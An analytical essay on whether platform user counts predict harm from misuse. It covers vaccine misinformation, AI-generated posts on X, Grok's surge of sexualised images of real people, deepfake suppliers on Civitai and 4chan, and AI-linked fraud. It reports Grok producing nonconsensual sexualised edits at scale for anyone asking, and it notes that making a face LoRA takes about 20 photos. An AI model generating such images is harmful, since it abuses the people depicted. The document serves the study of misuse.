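Allen, Watts and Rand (2024), in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, tried to measure the harm directly. They defined a story's impact as the number of people who saw it multiplied by its effect on each of them. To estimate the effect, they ran experiments that showed people headlines from 130 vaccine stories and asked whether they intended to get vaccinated. The best predictor of a drop in intentions was how strongly a headline suggested that the vaccine was bad for people's health. They then used crowd ratings and machine learning to predict the effect of 13,206 widely viewed links from the first three months of 2021, and combined these predictions with Facebook's data on views.

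False stories that fact-checkers had flagged did the most damage per view, but few people saw them. According to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024), flagged stories got about 8 million of the 2.7 billion views that the studied links received, or 0.3%. In total, unflagged stories that cast doubt on vaccines reduced vaccination intentions 46 times as much as flagged ones did. The most viewed of these unflagged stories was a mainstream outlet's report that a doctor had died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination. It had 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged stories combined.

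This is a serious problem for inferring harm from supersharers. Classifying by source counts a respected newspaper's alarming headline as harmless, so it leaves out what may have been the largest cause of vaccine hesitancy on Facebook. The harm from such headlines also supports using user numbers as a predictor, because a mainstream story does damage by reaching tens of millions of people on a huge platform and would reach far fewer on one a hundredth of the size.

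Little of this harm counts as misuse, however. The newspaper that reported the doctor's death was presumably not trying to put people off vaccines. The flagged stories are more relevant to how much harm people do on purpose, and their small audience suggests that this harm was modest compared with the harm from ordinary journalism. Allen and colleagues did not set out to measure how many people were behind the flagged stories, so their results neither support nor contradict the finding that a few people do most of the sharing.

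The estimate is also limited because it covers links but not memes or videos that people uploaded directly, and it extrapolates from 130 headlines to thousands. It relies on stated intentions, which don't perfectly predict who later gets vaccinated. But the 46-fold gap could remain large despite considerable error, because most of it comes from view counts, which Facebook recorded directly.

The same view counts allow a rough check of the argument over the twelve. Low-credibility websites received 5.1% of the views in this data. If Facebook's 0.05% refers to a similar mix of content, the twelve's own posts and links drew about 1% as many views as all low-credibility websites and about 17% as many as the flagged stories. Either share would be large for a dozen people, but both are far below 73%.

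### Does AI widen the group?

Cheap text and image generators could spread misuse more evenly by letting many more people produce convincing falsehoods, or concentrate it by letting the most determined few produce far more than before. The best available measurements come from X.

Chen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X*, analysed 24.7 million posts about the US election from July to September 2024. Their detectors classified 1.4% of the texts and 12.3% of the images as AI-generated. About 3% of the people who posted text posted 80% of the AI-generated text, and about 10% of those who posted images posted 80% of the AI-generated images.

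| Content | Accounts counted | Accounts behind 80% of it | Share of accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake-news links, 2016 | 16,442 | about 16 | 0.1% |
| Fake-news links, 2020 | 664,391 | 2,107 | 0.3% |
| Other political news links, 2020 | 664,391 | 11,199 | 1.7% |
| AI-generated text, 2024 | 3,108,782 | about 93,000 | 3% |
| AI-generated images, 2024 | 379,025 | about 38,000 | 10% |

The last column exaggerates the contrast, because the voter panels included people who posted nothing about politics and the 2024 data did not. Comparing only the people who shared the content in question is safer. In 2020, supersharers were at most 17% of those who shared fake news. In 2024, the 93,000 accounts behind most of the AI text were more than half of the 171,000 that posted any, and the accounts behind most of the AI images were 43% of those that posted any. Many people posted AI-generated content,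 and most of them did so only once or twice.

Two things weaken this as evidence about misuse. Much AI-generated content is harmless, such as an obvious cartoon of a candidate, and Chen and colleagues did not separate it from attempts to deceive. The text detector may also have made many mistakes. It scored 0.96 out of 1 on a test in which half the tweets were AI-written, but only about one in a hundred was in the real data. If it wrongly flagged even 1% of human tweets, most of its detections would be errors. These errors would fall on ordinary users more or less at random, making AI text look more evenly spread than it is.

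Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs come closer to measuring deception in *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (2025). They collected 82,076 posts that X users had marked as misleading between January 2023 and January 2025 through Community Notes, the site's crowdsourced fact-checking system. About 7% contained AI-generated material. The accounts that posted it were newer and had fewer followers, averaging 596,000 compared with 882,000 for accounts that posted other misleading content. After adjusting for the account and the content, AI-generated posts received about 16% more reposts than other misleading posts. An image generator may therefore help a small account reach people it could not have reached before.

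Drolsbach and colleagues also found fewer misleading posts per author for AI-generated material, 1.44 compared with 2.43. Some of this gap arises because there were about thirteen times as many other misleading posts, and a small random sample of a large collection will contain fewer posts per author than the whole. The lower figure therefore doesn't by itself show that a wider group shared the AI-generated material. Community Notes also miss posts that few people see, which probably include most posts from small accounts. The AI-generated posts were less believable on average, so extra reposts need not mean extra harm.

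The evidence leans towards a wider group, at least for images. This also fits the behaviour of the supersharers of 2020, who wrote almost none of their own material and had plenty of other people's to pass on. A text generator would not have removed any obstacle for them. People who previously had nothing striking to post have the most to gain from a generator.

Automated posting would remove the limit that retweeting by hand imposes. Chen and colleagues found that the most influential sharers of AI-generated content looked more automated than the rest. The finding needs confirmation, because the bot-detection tool they used had given wrongly high scores to more than nine in ten of the supersharers that Baribi-Bartov and colleagues checked. If it is right, the number of people behind the accounts could be falling even as the number of accounts rises, because one operator with a language model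 may run hundreds of them. Both studies count only accounts.

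## Measurements of who makes sexual deepfakes

Making a sexual deepfake used to take more effort than sharing a false story. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, describe four steps: find a tool, get a picture of the target, generate the fake in private, and post it somewhere else. In December 2025, Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began editing photos on the social network X, which xAI also owns. Anyone could then reply to a stranger's photo with a one-sentence request, and Grok would post the edited photo publicly in the same thread.

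Outsiders could count the images because they were public, and the counts allow a rough comparison between services, which was not possible with the studies of fake news. Later work also shows how many people made the requests.

### The surge on X

Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, used counts from a company that collects posts on X. Grok posted 311,762 images on X in the nine days before 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini, and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after. Output rose fourteenfold, and X's user numbers cannot have grown that much in nine days.

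Conger and colleagues then estimated how many of the images were sexual. They ran two AI models on 525,000 images from the first week of January, one to find images of women and the other to judge whether an image was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. Their deliberately cautious estimate was 41%, or 1.8 million images. CCDH, the campaign group behind the "Disinformation Dozen" figure, took a random sample of 20,000 images from 29 December to 8 January. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the group classified 12,995 of them (65%) as sexualised, which implies about 3 million of the 4.6 million images Grok made in that period.

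With a random sample of 20,000, chance would move the result by less than one percentage point, so the gap between 41% and 65% must come mainly from what each team counted. CCDH included men and children, and its definition covered people in swimwear. It also ignored users' prompts, so its figure mixes altered photos of real people with pictures of people who don't exist, as Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out. The number of sexual deepfakes, meaning fakes of real people, was lower than 3 million by an unknown amount.

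### Grok and other services

Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, monitored Grok's account for 24 hours on 5 and 6 January and counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressed images an hour. The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026), which reprints a Bloomberg article, reports that the other top five websites for such images averaged 79 an hour, which could mean 79 combined or 79 per site. heise online's *At times, thousands of sexualized deepfakes per hour from Grok* treats 79 as the combined figure. If that is right, Grok made 85 times as many images as all five sites together. If 79 is the average per site, Grok made 17 times as many as the five combined.

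MrDeepFakes, one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes until it closed in 2025, held 43,000 videos at its peak. At the rate Oh measured, Grok posted that many images in under seven hours, although a fake pornographic video is usually far more explicit than a picture of someone in a bikini.

The evidence so far seems to fit the idea that user numbers predict harm, since X is much larger than any site built to undress people. But ChatGPT has many more users than Grok and can also edit photos, and no comparable flood of images appeared. When Bloomberg tested it, ChatGPT replied that it could not edit photos of real people to put them in sexualised clothing. *Grok’d*, a rapid analysis by the Centre for Information Resilience, reports that ChatGPT and Google's image tool Nano Banana were far less visibly abused, and attributes this to basic safeguards such as filtering unsafe prompts.

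The word "visibly" matters because Grok published its images, while ChatGPT sends them only to the person who asked, so nobody outside OpenAI can count them. The figure of 79 an hour has the same problem, because undressing apps also deliver their images privately. Still, ChatGPT's filters clearly stopped requests that Grok accepted, and a user count would have ranked the two chatbots in the wrong order for visible abuse.

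X's size did matter in another way, because the platform already held the photos, the people willing to alter them and an audience for the results. The Star describes a 23-year-old student who had posted a picture of herself with her boyfriend in a bar. One stranger had Grok remove the boyfriend and put her in a bikini, and a second had it replace the bikini with dental floss. The same missing safeguard would have exposed far fewer people to this abuse on a network with a thousandth of X's users.

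### Grok before and after the restrictions

Comparing Grok's output at different times avoids many of the differences between companies. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) analysed more than 20,000 images that Grok generated between 25 December and 1 January. Of these, 53% showed people in minimal attire, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. AI Forensics' follow-up, *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), found that the proportion of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen below 10% on 13 and 14 January.

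Around 9 January, X limited image requests to paying subscribers, and on 14 January it announced that Grok would no longer edit real people into revealing clothing. Most of the measured fall in the proportion of sexual images came before the 14 January announcement. The paywall reduced the number of people who could make images, but this would not have changed the proportion if the remaining users were the same kind of people. Either the paywall disproportionately drove away misusers, or X had already tightened its filters. AI Forensics interprets the figures as a sign of tighter filters.

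The proportion fell by more than four-fifths in about two weeks, whichever explanation is right. A regulator who tracked only X's monthly users would have had no reason to expect the drop.

The true fall in harm may have been smaller than the measured one, because some users may have moved to Grok's own app and website, where outsiders can't count what they make. The app and website remained more permissive. AI Forensics reports that they could still produce full nudity and sexual acts, and CIR's analysts found that the website didn't require a login.

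### Who made the requests

None of the January estimates shows how many people were responsible. The best count comes from Fontana and colleagues and covers 19 February to 27 March 2026, when the restrictions were in force. They used ten research accounts to open Grok's public replies page at random times and save the latest conversations, about twenty at a time, collecting roughly 2 million in total. Grok had generated an image in 51,477 of these, and the images were still retrievable in 50,041.

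An AI model that reads both text and images flagged 2,643 conversations in which a user seemed to have requested and received an intimate image of a real person. A human annotator reviewed all of them and confirmed 1,526, or 3% of the image conversations. In 57 of these, the user claimed to be the person in the picture, so a few may have been consensual. The 3% is not comparable with the 53% that AI Forensics found in December, because Fontana and colleagues required an explicit request about a real person, while AI Forensics counted anyone in scant clothing.

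The 1,526 cases came from 839 accounts, out of 19,998 that had asked Grok for any image.

| Accounts | Number | Share of all image requesters | Confirmed cases | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine most active | 9 | 0.05% | 309 | 20.3% |
| Other repeat requesters | 161 | 0.8% | 548 | 35.9% |
| Seen once | 669 | 3.3% | 669 | 43.8% |
| No confirmed case | 19,159 | 95.8% | 0 | 0% |

Fewer than 1% of image requesters (170 accounts) were responsible for 56.2% of the cases. The percentage of requesters is so small mainly because 96% of accounts had no confirmed case. Those 170 accounts are the top 20% of the 839 accounts with at least one confirmed case, and it is not unusual for 20% of offenders to commit 56% of offences.

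Grok cases were spread across a larger share of accounts than fake news on Twitter, most clearly at the 80% cut-off that the Twitter studies used. Reaching 80% of the Grok cases takes 534 accounts, made up of all 170 repeat requesters and 364 others. These accounts are 2.7% of image requesters, whereas 0.3% of the Twitter panel posted 80% of its fake-news links. They are also 64% of the accounts with a confirmed case, whereas the heaviest sharers on Twitter were at most 17% of those who shared fake news.

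Measured against X's entire membership instead of its image requesters, the same cases would have looked far more concentrated.

### What a sample of conversations misses

Sampling conversations can make a persistent user look like a casual one. Suppose everyone who asked for deepfakes asked for exactly five, each in a separate conversation, and the researchers sampled one conversation in ten. About 59% of these people would never appear in the data. Of the rest, 80% would appear only once. In the real data, 80% of the 839 accounts also appeared once.

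Real behaviour was clearly less uniform than this, since the nine most active accounts averaged 34 cases each. But the example shows that appearing once in a sample is weak evidence of having made only one request. Everyone who appears twice made at least two requests, and some who appear once did too, so repeat requesters probably caused more than the measured 56%. A sample also misses light users much more often than heavy ones, so a complete record would contain many more requesters, and the most active nine would be a smaller fraction of them. Both errors make misuse look more evenly spread than it was.

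Nobody outside X knows what fraction of conversations the researchers collected. Just before the surge, Grok posted about 35,000 images a day. If it was still posting that many in February and March, the sample included around 4% of the images from those months. The paywall probably reduced the total, which would make the sample's share higher.

The paywall also complicates the comparison with January. People who pay for a subscription and find ways around a filter are probably more determined than those who tried a free novelty over the new year. Misuse may therefore have been spread more evenly across users during the surge than after it.

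CIR's snapshot of one hour on 7 January is the only evidence on individual accounts from the surge itself. Its analysts found about 1,640 requests and concluded that prolific posters were responsible for a substantial part of the abuse, but they published no figure. They searched by keyword, and an hour is too short to show who comes back the next day. CIR describes the findings as indicative.

### Paid requests at Civitai

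*A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) avoids the sampling problem by covering nearly all the public "bounties" on Civitai, a site where people share image models and the pictures they make with them. A bounty is a request with a reward, usually worth a few dollars, for whoever fulfils it. Of 4,847 bounties posted between October 2023 and January 2025, 323 asked for depictions of real people, and 289 of those targeted women.

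The most active 20% of deepfake requesters posted 56% of the deepfake requests, and the Gini coefficient was 0.45. The figures were similar for other safe-for-work content, at 53% and 0.41, and were 49% and 0.37 for explicit content.

In Ghosh and colleagues' data, deepfake requests are only mildly concentrated, barely more than harmless requests and far less than in Pareto's 80/20 split. Banning the top fifth of requesters would still have left nearly half the requests. These numbers don't support the paper's statement, at one point, that concentration is strong and a small group drives most deepfake activity.

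This result has two limitations. Only 24 of the 323 requests were explicit, because Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people, so the study mostly measures demand for something less harmful. Requests may also be more evenly spread across users than the resulting images. Most bounties on the site asked for a LoRA, a small add-on file that lets an image model depict something new, such as a particular person's face. Someone who obtains a LoRA of an actress can make thousands of pictures at home without another request.

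### A few suppliers, many users

Far fewer people make deepfake models than use them. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found 34,439 models on Civitai with the tag "Celebrity", almost all of which produced realistic images of a named person. Users had downloaded these models 14.9 million times since November 2022, but only 2,804 accounts had uploaded them. On average, each of these accounts had uploaded 12 models, which together had been downloaded 5,300 times.

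Uploads were also uneven among these suppliers. One account had posted 975 models. About half the uploaders had posted just one model each, and together they provided 4% of the total.

These figures show how one supplier can enable thousands of others, although the number of downloads isn't the number of people, and many of these models may never have produced a sexual image. Making a LoRA takes as few as 20 photos, a good consumer graphics card and about 15 minutes. That is easy for a hobbyist but still more than most people will do, while using somebody else's LoRA takes less effort.

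Hawkins and colleagues also compared Civitai with Hugging Face, a more general repository that then hosted over 1.2 million models. Among the popular variants of two image-model families, they classified 1,884 of 10,191 on Civitai as deepfake models (18%), against 197 of 5,158 on Hugging Face (4%). They selected models slightly differently on the two sites, but that probably doesn't explain a nearly fivefold difference. Hugging Face prohibited content published without the consent of the people it depicted, whereas Civitai at the time allowed models of real people as long as the sample images were not suggestive. The number of models a site hosted was a poor predictor of how many were for deepfakes.

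Similar suppliers operate on 4chan, a message board where most people post anonymously. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, studied its Adult Requests board for 41 days in early 2026 and identified 24,105 sexual deepfakes, a third of them videos. Sixty-one people who used a name and posted at least five items accounted for 20.7% of the total. The top ten accounted for 13.5%, and one person posted 780 items.

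The real concentration could be much higher than measured. About 91% of posts on the board had no name attached, so the other 79% of the deepfakes might have come from thirty people or three thousand. The 13.5% is best read as the minimum share made by the ten most productive people.

Demand far exceeded what these suppliers could or would produce. Cui and colleagues counted 16,876 requests and could match only 22.6% of them to a response, though their face-matching software probably missed some. Requests peaked when the most productive supplier opened new threads. The amount of abuse on this board depended heavily on whether a handful of people were active that week, so little could be inferred about it from the number of visitors.

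Suppliers also teach others to make deepfakes. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) analysed 282,154 posts from a different 4chan board between June and November 2025. Only 1.3% of the posts came from "educators", people who shared guides or helped others fix problems. The researchers could follow 71 named users who began making deepfakes during the study, and 40 of them (56.3%) had interacted with an educator beforehand. This doesn't prove that the educators caused the change, since people who already plan to make deepfakes have good reason to ask for help.

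On that board, ten people wrote 65.7% of all posts by named users. By contrast, Medeiros and colleagues found that a broad, shifting group of people advertised commercial undressing apps on Reddit. Of 17,386 authors on six forums about AI pornography, 1,543 mentioned such an app, and the average promoter posted referral links only 2.4 times. The apps reward customers who recruit others, which gives many people a small reason to post.

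Because these studies use different cut-offs, it helps to convert each result into a tail exponent with the top-share formula.

| People compared | Top group | Its share of their activity | Implied α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts with a confirmed Grok deepfake | top 20% | 56% | 1.6 |
| Deepfake requesters at Civitai | top 20% | 56% | 1.6 |
| Named suppliers on 4chan's Adult Requests board | top 16% | 65% | 1.3 |
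| Named users on the other 4chan board | top 3% | 66% | 1.1 |
| Repeat sharers of fake news on Twitter, 2020 | top 17% | 80% | 1.1 |

Each exponent is a rough estimate because it comes from one point on a curve, although the nine most active Grok accounts give almost the same value as the 170. The 4chan rows cover only people who chose a name, and the second row includes ordinary conversation. Subject to these limits, requests for deepfakes appear less concentrated than their supply.

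### The closure of MrDeepFakes

If a few suppliers and sites mattered so much, we might expect closing a major site to reduce the total. MrDeepFakes shut down in early May 2025 after a service provider dropped it. A week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act, which made publishing sexual deepfakes without consent a federal crime.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, looked for the effect on three other sites. They compared activity in each site's deepfake section with a weighted mix of its other sections, mostly ordinary pornography, chosen to match the deepfake section's activity before the events. They estimated the effect as any difference between the two after the events.

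A large forum that the researchers call Website A gained 737 more deepfake posts a week than expected, along with 111 more new contributors. 4chan's Adult Requests board, which averaged about 10,000 posts a week, had an increase of about 3,300. On a third site, AI-generated posts rose by 103 a week, while posts labeled "Fakes" and "Celebrities" showed no significant change.

Displacement from MrDeepFakes can explain only part of this. The site had published 48,734 posts over seven years, or about 134 a week, so the extra posts on Website A alone were more than five times that rate. Activity there also began to climb in March, before either event. Better image generators may explain much of the increase. They would increase posting in a deepfake section but not in the comparison sections, so the method would wrongly count their effect as part of the effect of the closure and the new law.

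Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro acknowledge that they can't separate the two events or rule out other causes, including British online safety rules that took effect in March. The American law was also not yet fully in force, because platforms had until May 2026 to set up an image removal system. Their findings do make it unlikely that the closure caused a large, lasting fall in deepfakes elsewhere. The closed site's user count fell to zero, but its former users could still make and request deepfakes on other sites.

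Civitai's decision to remove models of real people, also in May 2025, may have had a similar side effect. Medeiros and colleagues saw a brief rise in mentions of models and related tools on 4chan that July and August. One user complained of having to make new private models after Civitai's ban.

### When misuse takes one sentence

The Grok data are some of the best evidence that a few determined people don't do most of the harm. In these data, 669 accounts had only one confirmed deepfake each, and together they made 44% of the cases. About one in 24 image requesters had at least one confirmed case, even with a paywall and filters in place. Sampling exaggerates how many of these accounts were one-off users, but it can't explain the number of people involved.

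Counting images may also understate the harm that occasional users do. A single fake of a classmate sent round a school can hurt the victim more than fifty fakes hurt a film star. Cui and colleagues found that 75% of the requests on 4chan's Adult Requests board were for people who were not celebrities. According to Medeiros and colleagues, since 2023 nearly 90 schools in 28 countries have reported students using AI to make sexual images of classmates, with at least 600 known victims. Those cases come from many separate groups of teenagers rather than a few prolific accounts.

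When a misuse takes less effort, more people can do it, so the total harm should more closely follow the number of people with access. On 4chan, most requests went unanswered because someone with the right skills and equipment had to choose to fulfil them. Doubling the number of visitors would have added many requests but perhaps nobody able and willing to fulfil them, so the number of deepfakes might hardly have changed. Grok answered requests at once, and the user only had to type a sentence. If X had doubled its users in early January, it would probably have had about twice as many people willing to type that sentence, and roughly twice as many deepfakes.

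Total misuse may grow faster than that. Requests to Grok were public, so each one showed other users what was possible, and Musk's post set off the sharpest rise. Users who imitate one another have more examples to copy on a large platform. But imitation makes the total harder to forecast, because it can increase misuse many times over while the number of users stays the same.

User numbers should therefore work best for comparing tools that are equally easy to misuse. Differences in safeguards mattered more than differences in user numbers between Grok and ChatGPT, and between Grok in December and Grok in mid-January.

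Wider participation also limits what a company can achieve by banning people. If X had banned every account in the Fontana sample after its first confirmed deepfake, it would have prevented at most 687 of the 1,526 cases, because the other 839 were the first from their account. That is 45%, compared with the two-thirds estimated for suspending Twitter's supersharers. The share for X would be higher if many of the accounts' first recorded deepfakes were really repeat offences. In the earlier example, where everyone made five deepfakes, banning people after the first would prevent 80%. But the first image would still reach its victim unless a filter blocked the request.

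## Financial records and surveys of fraud

Most of the harm from fraud is lost money, so it is easier to compare between cases than the harm from deepfakes, where a count doesn't show whether one image did more damage than another. Several kinds of records track fraud losses, and each has its own gaps.

| Record | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Victim complaints | Losses that victims notice and report | Unreported losses and, usually, who was responsible |
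| Blockchain payments | Cryptocurrency sent to wallets with known links to scams | Bank transfers, cash, and wallets nobody has identified |
| Advertising records | What suspected fraudsters pay a platform | What their victims lose |
| Court and sanctions cases | How one organisation worked and what it took | Organisations nobody has caught |
| Surveys | Losses that people describe, reported or not | People who refuse to answer, and most of the rare, very large losses |

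AI companies also ban accounts for fraud, but a ban doesn't reveal how much the account holder stole.

Complaints and surveys measure losses per victim, but how concentrated harm is among users depends on losses per offender, which can be very different. A gang that takes $500 from each of 100,000 people steals $50 million, although none of its victims would stand out in a list of losses.

### Complaints to the FBI

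The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects reports from victims of online crime. Its *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) was the first to count AI-related complaints separately. According to PPC Land, 22,364 of the 1,008,597 complaints (2.2%) mentioned AI, and these accounted for $893 million of the $20.877 billion in reported losses (4.3%).

The average AI-related complaint involved a loss of about $39,900, roughly twice the average for other complaints. This gap may come from the type of fraud rather than the use of AI. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that investment scams accounted for $632 million, or 71%, of the AI-related losses, compared with 41% of all losses.

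The FBI counts a complaint as AI-related only if it refers to AI, so the victim usually must have noticed that AI was used. Victims are less likely to notice a more convincing cloned voice, and the FBI acknowledges that its AI figures may be too low. Some victims probably also blame AI for ordinary forgeries, and many people never report fraud.

The totals don't show how many offenders were involved either. Researchers can sometimes work this out by linking complaints. *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios*, a 2026 analysis of scam reports, connects two incidents if they share an internet address, domain, email address or phone number, and treats each connected group as a possible campaign. This method can undercount offenders if unrelated gangs rent the same server, and overcount them if one gang buys a new phone number and domain for every victim.

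### The Arup fraud

In January 2024, a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message, apparently from the company's chief financial officer, about a secret transaction. The employee then joined a video call with deepfakes of the officer and other staff. The South China Morning Post reports that the employee made 15 transfers to five bank accounts over a week, totaling 200 million Hong Kong dollars. Fortune (2024) puts the loss at $25.6 million.

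The loss in the Arup fraud equals the losses in about 1,240 average complaints to the FBI, at roughly $20,700 each. Large cases pull this average up, so the median loss is probably much lower. If it were $2,000, the Arup loss would exceed 12,800 median losses. Thirty-five frauds of this size would match all the AI-related losses in the FBI's 2025 figures.

The fraudsters can have added only a few people to the user count of whatever software they used. The loss was large mainly because the victim could authorise payments for a company with 18,000 employees. If they had used the same deepfake on a pensioner, they might have taken a few thousand dollars. Harm per misuser therefore depends on the target as well as on what the tool can do.

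We can't tell from one famous case how common such frauds are. Hong Kong police had never seen a fake video conference used this way before.

### How one survey answer can add $10 billion

Surveys can reach victims who never complained to anyone, but rare, large losses make their results unreliable. Microsoft researchers Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley argue in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011) that one or two answers can account for most of a typical loss estimate. The title refers to surveys of sexual behaviour, which a few "self-styled Don Juans" can distort (The Register, 2011).

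The usual method, which Florêncio and Herley (2016), in slides also titled *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*, write as a formula, is to add up the reported losses and scale the sum to the whole population:

estimate = (population / people surveyed) × total reported losses

If researchers survey 1,000 people in a country of 200 million, each answer stands for 200,000 people. One person who invents a loss of $50,000, or adds two zeros to a loss of $500, raises the national estimate by about $10 billion. No opposite mistake can cancel this error, because nobody can report a negative loss.

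Survey estimates of fraud losses can be far off even when everyone answers truthfully. Suppose that one person in 10,000 lost $50,000 in a population of 200 million, so the true total is $1 billion. A random survey of 1,000 people has a 90% chance of including no victims and estimating zero. It has a 9% chance of including exactly one victim and estimating $10 billion. The average over many such surveys would be right, but any single estimate would be far from the true total.

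People who refuse to answer add another error. If victims are twice as likely to respond as everyone else, perhaps because they are angry, the estimate roughly doubles.

The same weakness affects any estimate from such a survey of the share of losses suffered by the worst-hit people. One false answer can make it look as if 0.1% of people suffered most of the losses. Surveys are therefore poor evidence that losses are concentrated, even though that concentration is the main reason they fail.

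The FBI adds up reported losses without multiplying them, so a false complaint of $50,000 adds only $50,000 to its total. Estimates that adjust for unreported fraud can magnify that error. *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (Pacifici, 2026) reports a Consumer Federation of America estimate of $148.2 billion for 2025, about seven times the FBI's figure. If an estimate multiplied every reported loss by seven, the false complaint would add $350,000. That method would also assume that people leave large losses unreported as often as small ones.

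### Cryptocurrency payments and AI vendors

Blockchain records come closer to measuring harm per offender, because anyone can look up how much money a wallet has received, although it is hard to work out who owns the wallet. Chainalysis, a company that traces these payments, found that at least $14 billion went to scams in 2025 and expects the total to pass $17 billion as it identifies more wallets.

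*Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven* (2026), submitted to a US Senate committee, presents the company's comparison of two groups of scams. Wallets in the first group had visible payment links to Chinese vendors of AI tools, such as face-swap software and language models, while those in the second did not.

| | Link to AI vendors | No visible link |
|---|---|---|
| Average revenue per operation | $3.2 million | $719,000 |
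| Median daily revenue | $4,838 | $518 |
| Average transfers per day | 35.1 | 3.89 |

The size of the operations could explain why AI-linked scams earn 4.5 times as much as others. Large operations can afford more tools, and they make more payments, which gives an investigator more chances to find one that went to an AI vendor. Suppose large operations earn $5 million each and small ones $500,000, whether or not they use AI. If 60% of the AI-linked group and 5% of the other group were large, the averages would be $3.2 million and $725,000, almost the same as the reported figures, even though AI had contributed nothing.

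Another comparison in the testimony makes this kind of selection more plausible. Scams that used phishing kits, ready-made packages for building fake websites, brought in 688 times as much money as regular scams. Asia Times reports that some of these kits probably cost less than $500. The buyers were probably larger operations to begin with, because hardly any scammer would go without a kit if a $500 purchase could multiply their income by 688.

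The comparison could also understate the effect of AI, because scammers who pay for a chatbot by card or use a free one are counted in the group with no visible link. This makes the two groups more alike than they should be.

Chainalysis also has a commercial interest in the subject. It sells tracing and fraud-detection software to governments and companies, and Burns Koven recommended in testimony that Congress encourage the use of such software, naming the firm's own product. This is a good reason to want someone else to repeat the analysis, though it doesn't mean the figures are wrong.

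### How unequal the operations are

Scam revenue appears to be very uneven, judging by the averages and medians in the testimony, which doesn't include the share earned by the top scams. A scam without an AI link that earned the median $518 a day would need nearly four years to reach the average total of $719,000. An AI-linked scam earning the median for its group would need about 22 months to reach that group's average of $3.2 million. Few scams seem likely to last that long, since CyberScoop (2024) reports that Chainalysis found their average lifespan fell significantly between 2020 and 2024. Most scams probably earn far less than the average, while a few earn far more.

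Chen, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Payload-based Transaction Phishing on Ethereum*, examined a type of theft in which victims approve a transaction without understanding what it does. They found 130,637 such transactions over a 300-day period, mostly in 2023, with losses of $341.9 million. They then grouped the thieves' addresses into organisations, based on how money moved between the addresses before it was cashed out. Five organisations had taken 40.7% of the money, or about $139 million.

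Scams on the dark web, which requires special software to visit, show a similar pattern. *The Devil Behind the Mirror* (2024) traced 1,396 illicit sites and found 66 campaigns that received 88.9% of the income. The largest campaign took a third of that money, and one of its email addresses was the contact for 92 sites.

Payments from phishing emails that demand cryptocurrency seem less concentrated. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content*, collected 2.9 million distinct phishing emails and extracted 2,539 wallet addresses from those that asked for cryptocurrency. Only 215 addresses received a payment. The top ten received 25.1% of the $414,979 total, and the largest received $19,463. These figures imply a tail exponent of about 1.8 among the addresses that were paid, which is a thinner tail than any in the earlier comparison of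 deepfakes and fake news. The real concentration is probably higher, because one gang may own many addresses.

These payments also provide a rare test of whether activity predicts harm. Among Bitcoin addresses that received money, the number of emails an address appeared in had almost no relationship to how much it earned, with a correlation of 0.02. The most common address appeared in 465 emails and earned only $1,801. Sending more emails did improve the odds of earning something. Addresses that received a payment had appeared in an average of 24 emails, compared with 1.7 for the rest.

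### What scammers pay Meta

Scammers also leave records when they buy advertisements. In late 2025, Reuters reported on internal Meta documents in articles reprinted in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. In one document from 2024, Meta put its annual revenue from "higher risk" scam advertisements, those with clear signs of fraud, at about $7 billion. According to another document, four fraudulent campaigns that Meta removed in 2025 had brought in $67 million a month in advertising revenue.

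Seven billion dollars a year is about $583 million a month, so the four campaigns would make up 11% of it. But the figures come from different periods, and Meta may not have counted all the campaigns' advertisements as "higher risk". Meta also projected that a broader category, which included illegal gambling and banned goods, would bring in $16 billion in 2024. The campaigns would make up 5% of that, which is still a large share for four campaigns on a platform with billions of users.

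A Meta spokesman told Reuters that the documents "present a selective view" of the company's approach. He called the estimate behind the $16 billion "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate advertisements, but declined to give a corrected figure. He also said user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% over 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising in 2025. Santa Clara County in California sued Meta over scam advertisements in May 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Sued by California County Over ‘Scam’ Advertisements* (2026).

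Advertising revenue is an imperfect measure of harm. Meta charges suspected scammers higher prices to discourage them, so its revenue per advertisement can rise while fewer people see the scams. A campaign that spends a million dollars on advertisements may steal ten million, or less than it spent.

The documents on China provide a better test of user numbers, because they follow one company over time. In 2024, scams and other banned content supplied about 19% of Meta's advertising revenue from China. A special enforcement team cut this to 9% in the second half of the year. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had climbed back to about 16%. The number of people using Facebook and Instagram can't explain a fall by half and a recovery within about a year. (Meta says that it always meant the team to be temporary.)

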